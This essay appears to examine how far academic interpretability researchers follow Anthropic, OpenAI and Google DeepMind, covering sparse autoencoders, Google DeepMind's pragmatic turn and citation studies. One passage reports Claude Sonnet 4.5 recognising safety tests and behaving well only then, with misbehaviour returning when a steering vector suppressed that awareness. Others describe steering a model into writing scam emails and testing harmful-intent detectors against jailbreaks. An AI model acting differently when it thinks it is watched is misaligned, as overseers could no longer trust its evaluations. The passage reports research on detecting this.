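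Experienced people mattered at least as much as code. Hoagy Cunningham led the independent 2023 study and co-wrote *Scaling Monosemanticity* eight months later. Callum McDougall co-wrote both of Anthropic's large studies, then led most of the work on Gemma Scope 2 at Google, using code adapted from the first release. Such hiring strengthened the companies' teams but took skilled people from groups that were already short of them.

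### Results from small models

Many of the field's most influential results came from models that almost anyone could have trained or downloaded. Anthropic's work on superposition and Nanda's on modular addition both used small networks, which fits Amodei's view that outsiders can do much of the research cheaply. He also recommends the subject to neuroscientists, because data is much easier to collect from an artificial network than from a brain.

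Outsiders also developed some of the companies' later ideas first, on a smaller scale. In 2024 Samuel Marks, David Bau, Yonatan Belinkov and three others built circuits out of sparse autoencoder features. Lieberum and colleagues wanted Gemma Scope to help researchers do much the same on larger models. In 2025 Anthropic built its graphs using much the same core logic as a 2024 method by Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Nanda. Only Nanda is known to have worked for one of the three companies at the time.

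University researchers were also moving to more modern models. Lieberum and colleagues grouped a 2024 study by Josh Engels, Max Tegmark and others with the Claude and GPT-4 studies, as work that applied sparse autoencoders to a single layer of a more modern model. Engels was a PhD student at the time.

OpenAI's paper suggests that the method didn't depend on GPT-4. When Gao and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-4 and on the small version of GPT-2, a model anyone can download, they got qualitatively similar results. Outsiders could probably have learned most of what the paper showed about training autoencoders.

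Work on large models did settle the important question of whether sparse autoencoders would work on anything much bigger than a one-layer transformer. Many people doubted it after *Towards Monosemanticity*. Anthropic calls the features from that paper's one-layer transformer rather superficial. In Claude 3 Sonnet, it found features for abstract ideas, such as keeping secrets, and features that responded to the same thing in several languages. Some also responded to pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Outsiders could have looked for similar features in a large open-weight model, but it would probably have taken them longer, and a result from a commercial product attracted more attention.

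### Claims about closed models

Limited access to closed models is the barrier that has eased least. Templeton and colleagues withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some of their graphs for safety and competitive reasons. Readers could browse examples of text that activated each feature but couldn't try new text. OpenAI released a similar viewer for its GPT-4 features, along with complete autoencoders for the small version of GPT-2.

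Published examples do allow some criticism. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's notes on the paper, praises the work but objects to naming features after the text that activates them most strongly. According to the notes, most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature has nothing to do with the bridge. The objection to the name is fair, since Templeton and colleagues had reported that weaker activations included other bridges and tourist attractions.

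Experiments on Claude are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic found a feature that was active when Claude read scam emails. When researchers amplified it enough, Claude wrote a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do. Users can't alter Claude's activations, so nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment without Anthropic's help.

Outsiders and rival companies can test the methods on open models, though. McDougall and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 handles an acronym for "National Data Authority", similar to one Anthropic had used. They confirmed that cross-layer transcoders give simpler graphs than single-layer ones, and they released their transcoders so anyone can repeat the comparison. This is good evidence for Anthropic's method, but it doesn't confirm any particular claim about Claude.

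Those claims need checking, because experts misread features even in easy cases. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, a task simple enough for them to test every combination. They first thought one feature stood for sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect worse mistakes with vaguer subjects, such as subtle differences between kinds of refusal, where nobody can test every case.

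Anthropic's 2026 paper on Claude's "global workspace" raises the same difficulty. Outsiders could look for a similar workspace in an open-weight model, and finding one would make Anthropic's claim more believable. Failing to find one would be weak evidence about Claude, because it might work differently. Testing Claude directly would require Anthropic's permission, as Goodfire's work inside OpenAI required OpenAI's.

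## Whether outside researchers follow the companies' changes of direction

If the three companies set the field's direction, outside researchers should change course when a company does. Three episodes allow a rough check: the rush into sparse autoencoders after October 2023, Google DeepMind's retreat from them in 2025, and OpenAI's losses of interpretability staff in 2020–21 and 2024.

An episode like this works as a natural experiment only if the company changed course for reasons that outsiders didn't share. If a company drops a method because a new paper shows that it doesn't work, outsiders who read the same paper may drop it too, and they will look like followers even if they ignored the company. Both sparse autoencoder episodes have this problem, but OpenAI's staff losses have less of it. Doubts about the method are an unlikely cause of those losses, because OpenAI published its GPT-4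 sparse autoencoder just after breaking up the team that made it.

### The rush after October 2023

Saphra and Wiegreffe write that Anthropic's work often becomes a focus for the whole mechanistic community. They give sparse autoencoders as their example and list 11 pieces of follow-up work from 2024. At least five came from the three companies: one from Anthropic and four from its competitors (three from Google DeepMind and one from OpenAI). Part of the follow-up work was therefore company staff responding to each other.

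Google DeepMind's team followed Anthropic especially closely. An early progress update from the team says it was inspired by Anthropic's monthly updates, and gives the team's two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

Outsiders could join in quickly because others built tools. The forum index *sparse autoencoders saes* dates Nanda's replication of Anthropic's paper to 23 October 2023, 19 days after the paper came out. A March 2024 post there introduced Neuronpedia as a way to speed up research on sparse autoencoders, and a visualisation library followed within a week. By October 2024, at least one project was using sparse autoencoders to write radiology reports.

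The best yearly figures come from *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), in which Lamsiyah, Danilov and two colleagues at the University of Luxembourg reviewed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders in language processing and related areas. One study dates from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to 12 October.

They warn against reading these numbers as a growth curve. Their search concentrated on 2024 to 2026, which keeps the 2023 figure low. They also date each study by the version they cite, which can be later than the first preprint. For example, they date the study by Cunningham's group to 2024, although it first appeared in 2023. A count of sparse autoencoder papers by their authors' employers is hard to find, so nobody can say what share of the later work came from outside the companies.

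The rush is good evidence that outsiders took up a method Anthropic had endorsed, but weaker evidence that they did so because of the endorsement. Cunningham's group had published similar results weeks earlier, and anyone with a graphics processor could try the method. A company team's retreat from the method is more informative. If outsiders were using sparse autoencoders mainly because prominent company teams did, many should have stopped when one of those teams lost interest.

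### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had lost interest in sparse autoencoders and described an experiment that had contributed to this. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a task that someone outside interpretability would care about, detecting harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B.

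The team compared two kinds of detector. One was an ordinary linear probe, which uses all the model's activations at one layer, and the other used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The team expected the probe to do at least as well on familiar kinds of request, because researchers train it for the task. But they thought the sparse autoencoder might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a classifier with only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

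The test was designed to expose accidental patterns:

1. The training set had 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another.
2. The team added jailbreaks to some harmful requests. These are pieces of text meant to get a model to comply, such as instructions to play a character.
3. It also turned some harmful-looking requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.
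4. The final test used 3,850 examples from different datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises that the detectors hadn't seen.

The team scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. Detectors that used a single feature couldn't fit the training set. Those that used about 20 features did well on familiar examples but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

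A further experiment suggests one reason. The team trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the model's real activations. The score fell by only 0.0018 on familiar examples, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, to about 0.951. At that score, a probe would rank about 49 pairs in a thousand wrongly, compared with about one for the probe on the real activations. The autoencoder had discarded information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar examples. Training it further on chat data reduced the drop only to 0.039.

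The sparse autoencoders did help the team find flaws in the training data. One feature separated the harmful and harmless examples suspiciously well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences between the datasets before the comparison. This helped the linear probe as well, so the published scores slightly understate what sparse autoencoders contributed.

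This was one concept in one model, and Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but not enough by itself to change their plans. Other negative results appeared at about the same time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on many datasets and found that simple baselines could match most of the apparent benefits of sparse autoencoders, including detecting accidental patterns. Apollo Research found that linear probes were also better than sparse autoencoders at detecting deception. Other groups reported poor results in removing knowledge from models and steering them.

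Smith and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. They made fundamental research on the autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had "somewhat over invested". They didn't tell others to stop, but they thought further work should concentrate on the method's known faults rather than on small improvements in how accurately it reconstructs activations.

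Some of the evidence that changed Google DeepMind's mind came from outside the company, but that evidence was less independent than it looks. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels did their study as Nanda's trainees at MATS, according to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, and Nanda and Rajamanoharan were co-authors. Apollo's study is better evidence that people outside Google DeepMind were reaching the same view independently.

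### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

By July 2025 Nanda's doubts went well beyond one method. Wiblin introduced their interview by saying that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. Nanda had moved from expecting a low chance of an enormous benefit to expecting a high chance of a medium one. Nanda also thought the field was probably too popular compared with other safety research.

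Around 1 December his team formally announced the change in *a pragmatic vision for interpretability*. The team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Instead it would choose a goal that matters for the safety of very advanced AI, find a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that goal, and start with the simplest method that might work. The team said that researchers following their curiosity should check after a fixed period, ideally two weeks, whether they had found anything that helped with such a task.

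Google DeepMind gave three main reasons for its change of direction. Models had become capable enough for researchers to study worrying behaviour directly. Ambitious reverse-engineering, by the team and by others, had made disappointing progress. And most existing techniques worked poorly on the systems that now mattered, which were large, acted in complicated environments and reasoned at length before answering.

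The team's favourite example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore built a steering vector:

v = (activations for "you're in a test") − (activations for "you are talking to a real user")

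Subtracting v from its activations made the model less likely to treat the situation as a test, and misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8%. But v might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it might have caused the misaligned behaviour rather than revealed it. Google DeepMind's team considered this and thought it unlikely.

Nanda thought the example showed how little the field's more elaborate methods had contributed. The technique that worked was a subtraction, and sparse autoencoders did no better at the same task. He said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024, when his team was mostly trying to improve how well its autoencoders reconstructed activations. He still rated autoencoders highly for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, though they did worse when a researcher already knew which concept to look for.

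The team publicly asked more researchers in industry and universities to take the pragmatic approach too. It also wanted some of the field to continue with basic science, though its members disagreed about how much. Because the request was public and came from a prominent company team, the episode is unusually useful for studying whether outside researchers follow the companies' changes of direction.

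The team also said that outsiders had made these points before it did, and thanked Stephen Casper, Jacob Steinhardt, Buck Shlegeris and others. The harmful-intent experiment was the kind of test that Casper had found missing from Anthropic's work in May 2024. Google DeepMind may have influenced the field less by having the idea than by making it respectable for mechanistic researchers to agree with it.

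### Objections to the new approach

The most serious objection in the replies was that researchers who must justify each project by its likely effects within ten years will avoid the questions that lead to major discoveries. The commenter who raised it argued that nobody could have predicted the practical value of understanding evolution or mechanics before Darwin and Newton worked out their theories. The commenter also worried that new researchers would give up on understanding intelligence before learning that anyone had tried.

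Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that many people sincerely believe such improvements can make AI much safer. Their disagreement depends on whether partial understanding is enough. A two-week limit will do harm if safety requires a theory of how minds work, but it will mainly prevent wasted effort if partial understanding catches most dangerous behaviour. The team conceded that undirected research might lead to important discoveries, but thought the field already had plenty of it because researchers enjoy it.

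*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the narrower criticism that usefulness and understanding are different goals and that researchers should be honest about which they are pursuing. The team had largely accepted this, saying that its new programme wasn't really mechanistic interpretability but that the name didn't matter.

A longtime critic of the field welcomed the change and called the outcome entirely foreseeable. He blamed the long dominance of reverse-engineering on a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah. If he is right, outsiders followed the field's leaders too readily, but they followed Olah as much as a company. The admiration for Olah began with his earlier work at Google and OpenAI.

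People also disagreed about how far to abandon sparse autoencoders. The blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* describes how people who had been excited about the method in 2023 and 2024 were now telling the post's author that it didn't work. The author thought they had overcorrected. Google DeepMind's retreat clearly affected what people said about sparse autoencoders. Dan Hendrycks cited it as evidence against the method in his essay for AI Frontiers, and the forum post *SAE vs. RepE* passed his argument on to more readers.

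### What researchers studied in 2026

It had much less visible effect on what they published. Lamsiyah and colleagues sorted their 138 studies by main topic, and the totals kept rising:

| Main topic | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of sparse autoencoders | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Methods for studying features | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Circuits and reasoning | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Safety and alignment | 2 | 6 | 9 |
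| Knowledge and retrieval | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Linguistic structure | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Text analysis | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Speech, images and other media | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| **Total** | **18** | **53** | **66** |

Most of the increase in 2026 came from speech, images and other media. Without that row, the totals are 52 and 55, so research on text had roughly levelled off with more than two months of 2026 left. These totals don't suggest a mass departure.

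The mix of studies shifted in a direction that Smith and colleagues had recommended. Studies whose main purpose was to design a better sparse autoencoder fell from 28% of the total in 2024 to 23% in 2025 and 15% in 2026. Researchers may have taken the advice, or the easy improvements may have run out. The numbers are small enough that classifying a handful of papers differently would change the trend.

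Another reason for caution is that a conference paper usually appears many months after the research begins, so much of the work published in 2026 started before the announcement of December 2025. These figures are a reasonable early test of whether people followed the March retreat, but it is too early to test the December appeal. People who followed that appeal might also not appear in a count of mechanistic interpretability papers, because work on reading a model's written reasoning or training a simple probe needn't be labelled that way. A future fall in the count could therefore mean that researchers had changed methods rather than left the field.

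Outside researchers seem to have changed their standard of comparison more than their choice of method. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues want researchers to compare sparse autoencoders with probes on the original activations, and they cite Kantamneni and colleagues in support. They also use that study to explain a conflicting result. Another group had found that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders beat simple ones, but its simple classifiers read only the last word's activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the simple classifier use the whole passage, comparable methods lost most of their apparent advantage. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that the two studies differed in other ways too, so the baseline may not explain all of the difference in results.

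Other researchers now also compare sparse autoencoders with other methods. In CLaS-Bench, which tests whether researchers can make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, a steering vector computed from ordinary activations scored 84.5 and one computed from sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. This result agrees with Google DeepMind's experience, although the two vectors used different layers of the model, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole difference.

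The companies also moved in different directions. Anthropic was still publishing new sparse autoencoder designs in June 2026, when participants in its fellowship programme described one that averages over whole turns of a conversation. In October 2025 Goodfire reported using sparse autoencoder probes to find personal information in a live product at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Google DeepMind's team called that work an interesting counterexample, although another method outperformed the sparse autoencoder when the data were only in English. Google DeepMind itself released more sparse autoencoders in Gemma Scope 2.

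That split makes the retreat a poor test of whether outsiders follow companies in general. A researcher who stayed with sparse autoencoders in 2026 might have been ignoring Google DeepMind, following Anthropic, or using the free tools Google DeepMind had released. The episode does show that researchers didn't quickly abandon the area en masse when one company changed its mind, even though it published evidence and made a direct appeal.

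A better test would compare people close to Google DeepMind with people with no connection to it. If Nanda's former trainees halved their sparse autoencoder work while everyone else continued as before, personal influence would be the likely explanation. If both groups cut back equally, they would probably be responding to the same evidence. Authors' names and former supervisors are mostly public, so somebody could make this comparison.

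### After OpenAI lost its researchers

Olah and his colleagues continued their research at Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, which lost its lead in the field. Anthropic's first interpretability paper came only eight months after the last article in their circuits series. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the later papers used the term "mechanistic interpretability" even more heavily, and it then became mainstream.

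Saphra and Wiegreffe write that when Olah's team switched from image recognition to language, the community around it switched too. This is the clearest case of outsiders changing direction along with a leading team, although many other researchers were moving to language at the same time because they were excited about GPT-3.

The break-up of OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024 had a similar result on a smaller scale. Leo Gao continued his interpretability research at OpenAI, while Jeff Wu, one of his co-authors on the GPT-4 paper, was at Anthropic by January 2025, according to the author list in the review by Sharkey and colleagues. Other groups kept using the team's methods and code, and conference papers on mechanistic interpretability rose sharply the next year, so the break-up didn't stop the field.

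This counts against the idea that the field depended on OpenAI in particular. The evidence is limited because OpenAI's group was small by then, and its main method was already public. Nobody has seen what would happen if Anthropic, which employs perhaps a third of the field's full-time staff, closed its team.

Most of these people went to other well-funded companies, mainly Anthropic and Goodfire, so their moves don't show that employers are unimportant. None of the leading researchers who left OpenAI is known to have rebuilt a large interpretability programme at a university. The record is consistent with the view that researchers don't need any one company, but it doesn't show whether they could continue their work without any of these companies.

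### Citations, hiring and the deaths of star scientists

Citations are another measure of influence. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2024) compared a decade of AI papers from universities and companies. Universities wrote the great majority, but papers with at least one company author received significantly more citations each and more attention online.

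Hiring could produce much of that difference. Suppose a university department has ten researchers. Nine of them average 10 citations per paper and the tenth averages 40, so the department's average is 13. If a company hires the tenth researcher and her work doesn't change, the company's average is 40 and the department's falls to 10, a fourfold difference caused entirely by hiring.

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, found that academics were more likely to move to industry if their work had more impact or if they worked on deep learning. Citations to their work rose after the move, but the increase faded over time. Companies therefore seem to temporarily increase the influence that these researchers already have.

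Companies hire outside researchers in interpretability too. Anthropic hired Hoagy Cunningham, for example, and Google DeepMind hired Josh Engels. Joint papers also make citation counts harder to interpret, because academics usually lead them but the citations count as a company's. The general finding probably applies to interpretability, but the size of the effect may differ, because Anthropic publishes much of its work on its own website, where citation databases can miss it.

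*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, comes closer to a true experiment. It examined what happened to research areas in the life sciences after 452 leading scientists died prematurely. Such deaths have little to do with whether a line of research is going well, so the study avoids the main weakness of the sparse autoencoder episodes. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in those areas. Other researchers published more, drew on different earlier work, and were disproportionately likely to write highly cited papers. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the leading scientists while they were alive.

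This suggests that a dominant interpretability team can hold back alternatives as well as attract followers. The complaint about "genius worship" is the same claim without the data. Olah's departure from OpenAI is a poor parallel, because he went on publishing and became more prominent. Google DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders is a somewhat better one. If the parallel holds, its former trainees should have done less work on them, and unconnected researchers should have done more, with new ideas.

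The 11 studies of speech, images and other media in 2026 may be an early sign that newcomers are arriving. Even so, the analogy with a scientist's death is loose, because a death leaves a gap in the field without discrediting the work, whereas Google DeepMind stayed in the field and said publicly that the method had disappointed it. It had also released thousands of free sparse autoencoders, which made the area easier to enter just as one of the leading teams was losing interest.
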